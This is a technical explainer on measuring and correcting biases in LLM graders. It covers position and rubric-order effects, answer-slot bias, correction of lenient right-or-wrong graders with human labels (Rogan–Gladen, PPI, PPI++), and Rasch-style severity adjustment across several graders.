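A common benchmark design always puts a fixed baseline first and each new model second. These comparisons never form a loop, so a bias towards the first slot looks exactly like a better baseline. Adding more models or questions doesn't help separate the two.

### Where averaging and the position term disagree

In the worked example, averaging the two orders gave a win rate of 55.0%, and the model gave 55.5%. Cai and colleagues prove that when there is a position effect, averaging always moves a win rate towards 50% but never changes which answer is ahead. The shift is tiny here but large for a strongly biased grader.

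*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the bias can be. Three graders compared news summaries in both orders. The table gives the number of pairs on which the verdict changed and how often the grader chose the same slot both times. The position terms are on the scale of the worked example, which is twice the paper's scale. A negative term means the grader favours the second slot.

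| Grader | Pairs with a changed verdict | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Position term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 |

If two summaries were equally good, the first would win only 24% of the verdicts that weren't ties with a term of −1.14, and about 1% with −4.70. DeepSeek likely has a small bias too, because a split of 68 to 38 would be unusual for a grader with no preference. Zhang and colleagues treat its term as negligible because the term's uncertainty range includes zero. All three graders lean towards the second slot, so pooling their verdicts from a single order would not cancel the bias.

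These effects are much larger than those Lukassen and colleagues found in 2026 LLM graders. The two studies used different graders and tasks, and the *BayesJudge* prompt allowed only a single letter as output, with no reasoning. An evaluator who uses a cheap grader with a similarly terse prompt may still see large position effects, even with a newer model.

For a grader like Claude Haiku 4.5 in this test, swapping removes the bias but also most of the information. Suppose it would prefer one summary 88% of the time without the position effect. With a position term of −4.70, that summary would win about 6% of the time in the first slot and almost always in the second, for an average of 53%. The log-odds model can recover the 88% from the 53%, but only if its formula holds exactly in this extreme range, where a small error in either rate has a large effect. Changing the grader or its prompt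 is safer than relying on this correction.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true bias. The estimate settled near the true value with both orders, but with only one order it stayed wrong even as more data arrived. On the real summaries, including a position term modestly improved predictions of held-out human and LLM verdicts, raising the average probability assigned to each item's verdicts by roughly 14%.

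*DIAL* tests what happens when the order is badly unbalanced. Its data contain more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM graders, collected in both orders on three benchmarks. Cai and colleagues selected five order-sensitive graders, kept only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order, and used the verdicts to predict human preferences. A model that pooled the verdicts and ignored the order became much less accurate. The models with a position term remained stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial graders that judged by position alone. Because the imbalance was so severe, this result gives little evidence of how much a position term would help an evaluator who has already balanced the orders.

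### When one constant term is wrong

The formula assumes that position shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question, but earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite found that sensitivity to order varies with the grader, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Position may affect a grader's choice only when the two answers are close in quality.

The split of 40, 30 and 30 is an extreme case. Position has no effect on 70 of the 100 questions and completely decides the other 30, so the term of 0.63 does not describe any single question. It still gives a sensible average for these two models because the evaluator saw both orders, but it becomes unreliable when the evaluator applies it to another pair.

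Suppose model C clearly beats B on 62% of questions and clearly loses on 28%, and position decides the remaining 10%. C's balanced win rate is 67%. If the evaluator shows C only in the first slot, the raw rate is 72%, which is five points too high. Subtracting 0.63 from its log-odds gives a corrected rate of 58%, which is nine points too low. The correction increases the error because C and B have fewer close calls than A and B.

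An evaluator can check for this by showing a sample of pairs in both orders and estimating the term separately for each task, and for close and clear comparisons. If the estimates differ by more than chance, one term is not enough. The sample must also be large enough to estimate the term precisely. In the first example, showing 100 questions in both orders gives the term to within about 0.2, and near an even split an error of that size moves a corrected win rate by five percentage points. This extra uncertainty offsets some of the saving from skipping the second call.

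A grader that ranks a whole list of answers at once needs fewer calls than one that compares every pair, but each answer can then appear in several positions, and a single term cannot describe the effects of them all. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed the most position bias when it ranked a list directly and the least when it first compared the answers two at a time. Yet direct ranking agreed best with the reference preferences, so an evaluator has to measure both position bias and accuracy.

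### The order of options in a rubric

A grader that rates a single answer still chooses from a list of levels. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* put five levels in ten orders to separate a preference for a place in the list from a preference for a score. Five orders ran upwards, each starting at a different level and wrapping around, and five ran downwards in the same way, so every score appeared twice in each place. Without position bias, a grader would choose each place 20% of the time across the ten orders.

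On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first place 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each place close to 20% of the time. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Gemma-3-12B favoured the last place when it rated stories and the first when it rated chatbot answers from one benchmark.

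Changing the number of levels did not remove the bias. It was usually weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine. Telling the grader to ignore the order had almost no effect, and presenting the levels as prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth stronger. Giving the grader two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

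Averaging over balanced orders cancels the effect, but it doesn't always bring the scores closer to human ratings. The study compared ten balanced orders with ten repetitions of the standard order, using six graders and two data sets with human ratings. Balancing significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of the 12 cases, by up to 0.08. The result was unclear in the other four, including Gemma-3-12B on the stories, where it had a strong position bias, so a large bias does not guarantee a large improvement. Other biases remain, and the human ratings also contain errors.

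Exact balance was unnecessary, since ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders captured 70% of the gain. Repeating the same order ten times captured only 8%, so the benefit came from varying the order and not simply from asking more often.

Balancing the order can change the ranking of answers even when it hardly changes the correlation. The study ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the standard order and once with the balanced orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and the data set. For GPT-OSS-120B, the grader with the least position bias, it still changed on 21% to 38%. A grader that favours each place equally often overall can still be sensitive to order on individual answers. Some of these changes may be due to ties, though. Repeating one order gives mostly whole-number scores, so several answers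 often tie, and averaging over ten orders separates them.

When a prompt asks for several ratings at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion such as coherence or relevance to another place in the list significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An evaluator who shuffles the levels therefore also has to shuffle the criteria, or rate each criterion in a separate call.

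### Answer slots in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the grader is usually a program with no position bias, but the tested model may prefer certain answer slots. The rubric results for Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B show that recent models can have such preferences. These preferences may differ in size on exam questions, because a model that knows the right answer can choose it wherever it appears.

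Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of the questions in a four-option test and picks slot A for the rest. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four slots, it gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right by luck and scores 70%, the same as if it guessed those at random. If 40% of the correct answers are in slot A, it scores 76%. If only 10% are there, it scores 64%. Two models that can work out the same share of answers can thus score 12 points apart if one defaults to a slot with 40% of the correct answers and the other to a slot with 10%.

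Spreading the correct answers evenly across the slots removes this advantage without extra model calls. Showing each question four times, with the correct answer in a different slot each time, takes four times as many calls but also reveals which answers depend on the slot. Averaging the four results gives 70%. Counting a question only if the model gets it right all four times gives 60%, because this removes the lucky guesses. Both figures are free of slot bias, but they measure different things, so an evaluator shouldn't compare scores from the two rules.

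Statistical correction also works here if the evaluator can see the tested model's probabilities. The evaluator reorders the options on a sample of questions and estimates how much probability each slot attracts regardless of its content. Suppose slot A attracts 34% and the others 22% each. On a new question, the model gives A 40%, B 35%, C 15% and D 10%. Dividing each figure by its slot's share and rescaling to total 100% gives A about 30% and B about 41%, so the corrected answer is B. This calculation assumes that the slot preference is the same on every question. It can fail for the same reason as a grader's constant term, for example because slot position may have no effect when the model is very confident in its answer.

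Whether to make this last correction depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how much the model knows, the evaluator should remove the effect of a preference for slot A. If it is meant to predict how often the model will answer people's multiple-choice questions correctly, the preference is part of the model's performance, so the evaluator should balance the answer key but leave the model's choices as they are.

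## Correcting a lenient right-or-wrong grader with human labels

Correcting for leniency requires trusted labels. An evaluator can expose position bias by swapping the order of two answers, but no comparable test reveals leniency. A grader that passes a wrong answer will usually pass it again, and only someone who knows the answer is wrong can identify the mistake.

### Two cases of leniency

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models grade all of the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but also the lowest sensitivity,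 accepting 83.8% of the valid feedback. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer graders may do better.

Overall accuracy was a poor measure of leniency because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a grader that passed everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Voting helped only a little, because more than a quarter of the invalid items passed all 14 graders. A simple majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four graders marked invalid raised this to 30.9%.

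Automated tests can be lenient graders too. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, uses them to grade patches. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. Across five models, the share of patches the maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed.

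Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, however, and accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their projects had merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which reduced the average gap to 24.2 points. If every patch that failed the tests deserved to fail, METR's counts imply that the tests had a specificity of roughly 56% before this adjustment and 65% after. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 patches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

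Part of the gap arises because the two graders check different things. The maintainers rejected some patches because the code didn't work or broke something else, but they rejected others for poor style, which the tests do not check. The tests are lenient on those patches only if the evaluation is meant to measure the share of patches a project would accept, rather than the share that work. The evaluator has to decide which share to measure before collecting labels.

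### Deriving the correction

The answers that a grader passes are a mixture of correct answers and wrong ones that slipped through. Let θ be the tested model's true accuracy, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The expected pass rate, p, is then

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The first term is the share of all answers that are correct and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong and pass. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q0) + θ(q0 + q1 − 1), and solving for θ gives

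θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

The grader from the first section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It would give a model that gets everything wrong a pass rate of 30%, and a perfect model a pass rate of 90%. True accuracy from 0 to 100% therefore maps onto a range of only 60 percentage points. The estimator corrects for this by subtracting 30 percentage points from the pass rate and dividing the result by 0.6.

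| True accuracy | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 27% | 36% | +26 points |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% | −6 points |

The error changes sign because a weak model produces many wrong answers that the grader can mistakenly pass, while a strong model produces many correct answers that it can mistakenly reject. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the model's true accuracy is (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 75% here. The grader's mistakes also shrink differences between models, so two models whose true accuracies differ by ten points have pass rates that differ by only six.

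A very lenient grader can look harmless if the evaluator tests it only on strong models. A grader with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, close to the typical values in Jain and colleagues' study, would give a model that is right 93% of the time a pass rate of 94.5%, only 1.5 points too high. The same grader would give a model that is right half the time a pass rate of 85.5%, which is 35.5 points too high.

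### How uncertain the corrected score is

Suppose the grader passes 600 of 1,000 answers. On a separate calibration set, it passes 90 of 100 correct answers and fails 70 of 100 wrong ones. The corrected accuracy is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 50%.

The raw score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of three points. The corrected score has a margin of about ten points, because the evaluator has estimated three quantities instead of one. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as the sum of three terms, divided by J²:

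| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass rate on n test answers | p(1 − p)/n | 0.000240 | 24% |
| The specificity, from m0 wrong answers | (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 | 0.000525 | 53% |
| The sensitivity, from m1 correct answers | θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 | 0.000225 | 23% |

The sum is 0.00099, and dividing it by 0.6² gives 0.00275. The square root of that is the standard error, 5.2 points. 1.96 standard errors equal 10.3 points, so the interval is about 40% to 60%.

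The first term shrinks as the grader marks more answers, but the other two do not, so the margin would be 8.9 points even with an unlimited test set. The factor (1 − θ)² appears because an error in the estimated specificity matters only for wrong answers, so it has a large effect on a weak model's score and almost none on a strong model's. Likewise, θ² scales the effect of an error in the estimated sensitivity.

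The division by J² makes the corrected score imprecise when the grader is poor. If J is 0.2, each point of error in the pass rate becomes five points in the corrected score. The formula can also give impossible results. In the example, a pass rate of 28% would yield an accuracy of −3%, which the evaluator would report as zero. A small negative value can arise by chance, but a large one suggests that the grader's error rates on these answers differ from those used in the formula.

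With few labels, the simple formula can give an interval that is too narrow. If the grader passed all 20 correct answers in a small calibration set, the formula would set the grader's sensitivity at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each group of calibration answers, and about two of each to the test set. They then shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the worked example, these adjustments barely change the interval, from 39.7–60.3% to 39.4–60.3%.

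They tested the corrected 95% interval on simulated data with the same error rates, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. For 21 levels of true accuracy, they repeated the evaluation 10,000 times. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at the few levels where the grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

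They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six older chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models over 100 random splits, each using 10% of the human votes for calibration. Its intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

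### Dividing the labels between right and wrong answers

Since errors in specificity and sensitivity do not matter equally, an even split of calibration answers is not always best. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best ratio of wrong to correct answers:

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, for example ten answers of each kind, to estimate the error rates, and then uses the rule to divide the remaining labels. In the worked example, the rule gives about 107 wrong and 93 correct answers, which barely changes the margin. For a model that is right only 20% of the time, it gives 141 wrong and 59 correct answers, and the margin falls from 13.2 points to 11.6.

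Evaluators can't tell which answers are wrong until someone labels them, so if only 7.5% are wrong, as in the feedback study, finding 100 wrong answers takes more than 1,300 labels. Picking out the answers the grader failed would find wrong answers faster, but it would also make the grader look stricter than it is, because the sample would leave out many of the wrong answers it passed. Evaluators can avoid the extra labelling if they already have a stock of labelled answers, provided that the grader makes the same mistakes on those as on the new ones.

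### When human labels alone do better

Suppose the 200 calibration answers were a random sample of the tested model's answers, and 100 of them were correct. The evaluator could then ignore the grader and report an accuracy of 50% from the human labels alone, with a margin of error of 6.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction removed the grader's bias, but its margin was 10.3 points, so the evaluator would have done better without the grader.

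Lee and colleagues work out when the correction can beat a plain count of the same number of human labels. If the test set is very large and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction does better only for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. Outside that range, a model's accuracy varies so little between samples that the plain count is hard to improve on.

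None of the seven graders checked on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini met it. So the outcome depends on the task as much as on the grader, and Arena votes are a demanding standard because people often disagree about which answer is better.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the calibration set only to estimate how often the grader errs. When the calibration answers are a random sample of the tested model's answers, the share that people marked correct is also direct evidence about the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that evidence too.

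In the example, the grader passed 60% of the 1,000 test answers. Of the 200 labelled answers, it passed 120 and people accepted 100, so its pass rate was ten percentage points too high. PPI subtracts this excess from the 60% pass rate and gets 50%. The evaluator doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the method works equally well for numerical scores.

PPI trusts the grader fully apart from its average error, which is unwise if its verdicts are only loosely related to the truth. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the grader adjust them:

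estimate = share that people accept + λ × (pass rate on the test set − pass rate on the labelled set)

The weight λ controls how much the grader's verdicts affect the estimate. Setting it to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Suppose people accepted 52% of the labelled answers, while the grader passed 62% of them and 60% of the test answers. The grader's higher pass rate on the labelled sample suggests that it was a little easier than the test set. PPI would therefore lower the human figure by two points, to 50%. PPI++ with a weight of 0.52 would lower it by about one point, to 51%.

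The best weight for this grader is 0.52. Answers it passes are correct 75% of the time and answers it fails are correct 12.5% of the time, a difference of 62.5 percentage points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the best weight is this difference multiplied by n/(n + m), where n is the number of test answers and m is the number of labelled ones. Here that is 0.625 × 1,000/1,200, or 0.52.

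| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±10.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.7 points |

Ordinary PPI is barely better than using the human labels alone, and with a poorer grader it would be worse. PPI++ avoids this by reducing the weight on the grader's scores towards zero as the grader gets worse, although the evaluator can estimate that weight badly when there are few human labels.

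Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds in general with large samples: a well-tuned PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the grader is perfect. They also estimate the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make all the observed verdicts and labels most probable. This method is as precise as PPI++, even though it models the grader with the same error rates as Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen is therefore less precise because it leaves out information, not because of how it models the grader.

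Their simulations had 2,000 answers, of which people labelled between 1% and 10%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. With only about 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was itself noticeably biased.

Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to grade Claude Opus 4 against three other models. These graders agreed poorly with the voters (J between 0.14 and 0.46). The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. A standard 90% interval from the human labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, even though each comparison had only 41 to 49 of them. PPI++ made the best use of the graders, but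 they were so weak that the evaluator would have done at least as well with only the human labels.

### How many labels a grader can save

In the worked example, PPI++ with 200 human labels gives an estimate as precise as 291 human labels would give on their own. Running the automatic grader on more answers would raise that equivalent number, but only to 320, even if the test set were infinitely large.

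The limit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited grading, each human label counts as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the grader. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so each label counts as 1.6. It would count as 2 if ρ² were 0.5, and as 10 if ρ² were 0.9.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the grader is no more accurate than the tested model, no correction method can more than double the effective number of human labels, or save more than half of them. For example, if the tested model is right 90% of the time and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are also 90%, then ρ² is 0.39, and each human label gives as much precision as at most 1.64 labels used without the grader. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice.

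This limit matters most when evaluating the newest and strongest models, since there may be no better model to grade them. It does not apply when the grader has an advantage, such as an answer key or a task that is easier to check than to do. If the same 90% grader grades a model that is right only half the time, ρ² is 0.64 and each human label can be worth almost 2.8 labels.

### When the labelled answers are not a random sample

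PPI++ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen but relies on a stronger assumption. Like PPI and human labels alone, it requires the labelled answers to be representative of the test set. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled set and the test set, so the share of correct answers can differ between them.

Suppose the calibration answers in the example had come from an easier set of questions, on which the model was right 75% of the time. The human labels alone would give an accuracy estimate of 75%. The grader would also pass 75% of the calibration answers, because its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out at that accuracy. PPI would therefore subtract nothing and give the raw 60%. PPI++ would give about 67%, further from the true 50% than the raw score. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 50%.

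Lee and colleagues confirm this in simulations that hold accuracy at 50% on the test set and vary it from 25% to 75% on the calibration set. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. But Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on both sets, and this can also fail, because a grader may miss more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, or more in one model's answers than in another's.

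An evaluator who can choose which answers to label should therefore draw them at random from the test set and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the labels come from an older calibration set with a different share of correct answers, or from one built with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, provided there is good reason to think the grader's error rates have stayed the same.

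### Deciding whether a model meets a requirement

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a model's error rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on true errors into a limit on the share of answers the grader marks wrong, then lower this second limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader. They aim to give a model whose true error rate is too high at most a 5% chance of passing.

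Suppose the limit is 20% wrong answers. The same grader fails 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, so it would fail 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22% of all answers from a model at the limit. The evaluator estimated these rates from 200 random answers, 40 of them wrong, and the grader has marked another 10,000. The formula subtracts four points from the 22% for uncertainty, so a model qualifies only if the grader fails less than 18% of its answers. The grader would fail about 18% of answers from a model with a true error rate of about 13%, so that model would have only an even chance of qualifying.

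If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the model would have the same even chance of passing at a true error rate of about 19%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap". If the evaluator tested the 200 human labels directly, the model would have an even chance at a true error rate of about 15%, so this grader makes the test harder to pass without making it any safer. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, the figure would be about 17%, and using the grader would be worthwhile.

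Feng and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on PPI can detect more of the models that meet a requirement. They prefer their own method because it shows how the result depends on each of the grader's error rates, which can help an evaluator choose between graders.

### Using partial knowledge of the error rates

An evaluator often knows a grader's error rates only roughly. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from the maximum-likelihood method but restrict the error rates to set ranges. These ranges can come from outside knowledge or from the labelled answers.

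The second option uses 75% intervals. For example, if the grader fails 28 of 40 wrong answers, its estimated specificity has to lie between about 61% and 77%. The range matters only when the many unlabelled verdicts would otherwise pull the estimate outside it, which is most likely when labels are scarce.

Each range is a 75% interval, so it misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and at least one of the two will miss in roughly 44% of evaluations. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less random variation. A narrower range reduces the variation further but increases the bias if it excludes the true rate, while a very wide range has no effect.

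In their experiments, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike, which is equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. A second version, which groups the answers by the grader's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group, lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when there were few labels. Recognising that a grader is more reliable on some answers than on others therefore seems to help more than limiting its average error rates.

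Jain and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy using human labels for other models. They apply the equation for the pass rate to every pairing of 14 models and 14 graders, then search for the model accuracies and grader error rates that best fit all 196 pass rates. Without any human labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points. With human labels for five models, the method estimated the accuracy of a sixth with an average error of 1.2 points.

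That result is less impressive because five of the six labelled models had similar accuracies, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model matches the average of the other five would be off by only 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every tested model, which an evaluator would need to check.

### Working with very few labels

Many teams have only a few dozen human labels, which makes the weight in PPI++ hard to estimate. A poor grader can look reliable by chance on a small labelled set and get too much weight. Arawjo addresses this in evalstats, a free Python package that selects statistical methods suited to small evaluations. The package repeatedly resamples the labelled answers to estimate how unstable the weight is, pulls it towards a safer value, and includes the remaining uncertainty in the result.

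The package applies PPI to nine common significance tests, including tests that compare ranks instead of averages. It doesn't report a corrected result if there are fewer than 15 human labels. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if its ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if its ρ² is below 0.2. The grader in the worked example has a ρ² of 0.375, just below the first threshold.

In one demonstration, a grader in "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a highly significant difference where none existed. The imagined researchers had taken sensible precautions, such as combining graders, setting aside a validation set and having two people score a random subset. They had also collected the labels that would have exposed the error, but used them only to report the level of agreement, not to correct the scores.

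However, software cannot make up for having too few human labels. With 25 random labels and the grader from the worked example, the human labels alone give a margin of error of about 20 points. PPI++ could reduce that to about 15 points at best, even if the grader marked a million more answers.

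## Adjusting for severity when several graders use a rating scale

A rating scale has no passes or fails, so an evaluator can't correct leniency with sensitivity and specificity. But if several graders score some of the same answers, the evaluator can see which are stricter and by how much. The evaluator doesn't need trusted labels for this comparison, but does need them to find out whether the whole group is too generous.

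### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. A board with thousands of essays can't ask every examiner to read every essay, so each candidate's mark depends partly on which examiner reads their essay. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, names the international PISA surveys and the American SAT and ACT among the assessments that rely at least partly on human raters.

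John Michael Linacre's 1989 book *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* set out a statistical remedy. The original Rasch model predicts whether a person will answer a question correctly from the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre's version adds the severity of the rater. In an AI evaluation, the quality of the tested model's answer takes the place of ability:

log-odds of the next higher score = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

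The log-odds compare two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 3. The item is a question or a criterion in the rubric. The step threshold measures how hard it is to get from one score to the next, whoever the grader is. Each step has its own threshold.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the item has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.2. For a lenient grader with a severity of −0.4, the log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, so when it gives one of those two scores, it gives the 4 about 77% of the time. For a strict grader with a severity of 0.6, the log-odds are 0.2, and it gives the 4 about 55% of the time.

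### Linking graders through shared answers

To separate severity from quality, the evaluator needs answers that more than one grader has scored. Suppose one grader gives model X an average of 4.1 out of 5, and another gives model Y an average of 3.4. If the two graders have no answers in common, the evaluator can't tell whether X is better or its grader is more lenient.

The evaluator therefore asks both graders to score the same 40 answers, and the lenient grader's scores are 0.9 points higher on average. Converting X's score to the strict grader's scale lowers it from 4.1 to 3.2, which puts Y ahead by 0.2 points.

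This reversal is uncertain because the 0.9-point gap between the graders is an estimate. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 across answers, the average gap can be estimated from 40 shared answers to within about 0.25 points. If each model's average also comes from 200 answers with a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on Y's 0.2-point lead is about 0.32 points. The correction removes X's apparent 0.7-point lead but doesn't show that Y is better.

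Subtracting 0.9 from every score is also only approximate. In the Rasch model, the difference in severity is constant in log-odds, but its effect in points shrinks near the ends of the scale. The table shows the expected scores when the graders' severities differ by 1 and the four step thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Quality of the answer | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Difference |
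|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 3.46 | 2.54 | 0.9 |
| Good | 4.10 | 3.29 | 0.8 |
| Excellent | 4.92 | 4.79 | 0.1 |

If the shared answers were middling and X's answers are typically good, the model lowers X's score to about 3.3 instead of 3.2, which cuts Y's lead roughly in half. Subtracting 0.9 would seriously overcorrect the score of an AI model with excellent answers. The shared answers should therefore cover the same range of quality as the answers whose scores need adjusting.

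The model can compare two graders who scored none of the same answers if each shares some answers with a third grader. The error grows with each link in such a chain, though. With two links of 40 shared answers each, the estimated difference in severity would be accurate to within about 0.35 points.

LLM graders are often cheap enough that every grader can score every answer, which avoids the problem. Each grader's severity then affects both models' averages and largely cancels when the evaluator compares them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this design to study 12 LLM graders, making more than 110,000 calls for about $460. The Rasch model and the simple averages gave the same order of graders from strict to lenient. The Rasch model is more useful when people do the grading and each can score only a few answers.

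### Relative and absolute leniency

Shared answers show only how severe graders are relative to each other. If the evaluator adds 1 to every grader's severity and 1 to every answer's quality, the two changes cancel and the model predicts the same scores. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies on the severity scale. Evaluators commonly set the average severity to zero, which makes the average grader fair by definition.

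Graders with similar severity can all be too generous. For example, three graders might score the same answers and give averages of 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. Trusted experts then score 50 of these answers and give an average of 3.2. The panel's average for the same 50 is 4.2, so the whole panel is about one point too generous.

The evaluator can use the experts' scores as anchors, fixing the quality of those 50 answers at the experts' values and estimating everything else relative to them. Anchors matter little for ranking models that the same panel scored, but they are essential if a model must average 4 before release, since a model that deserves 3.2 would otherwise qualify.

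*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, August 2026) compares an anchored scale with an unanchored one. It uses social media comments that people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether the comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. The researchers first let nine LLM graders set their own scale for 5,990 comments. This ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. However, the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale than on the human scale, so the same score could mean something different on each.

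They then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated only the LLM graders' severities and thresholds. For this they used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine graders were less severe than the median person, meaning here that they rated comments as hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and GPT-OSS-120B −0.76, a difference of 0.58, so GPT-OSS-120B's odds of choosing the next more hateful rating were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe. The unanchored scale could have shown how the graders differed from each other, but not that all nine differed from people in the same direction.

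### Modelling scores and graders in one regression

In the basic form of the regression framework that Dubois and colleagues presented in July 2025, each score depends on an underlying value:

underlying value = overall average + grader effect + tested-model effect

The model also estimates cutpoints that divide the underlying scale into scores. If the value, including random variation, falls between the third and fourth cutpoints, the grader gives a 4. Cutpoints are similar to the Rasch model's step thresholds, but a cutpoint separates all scores up to a given level from all higher scores, whereas a Rasch threshold compares only two neighbouring scores.

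In one example, two LLMs answer the same 50 questions, and a researcher and an LLM grader each score all 100 answers. The regression estimates that the LLM grader scores lower than the researcher and that the first LLM is better than the second. Because the regression estimates the grader's severity separately from the quality of the LLMs, the researcher can choose the better LLM without first fixing the grader.

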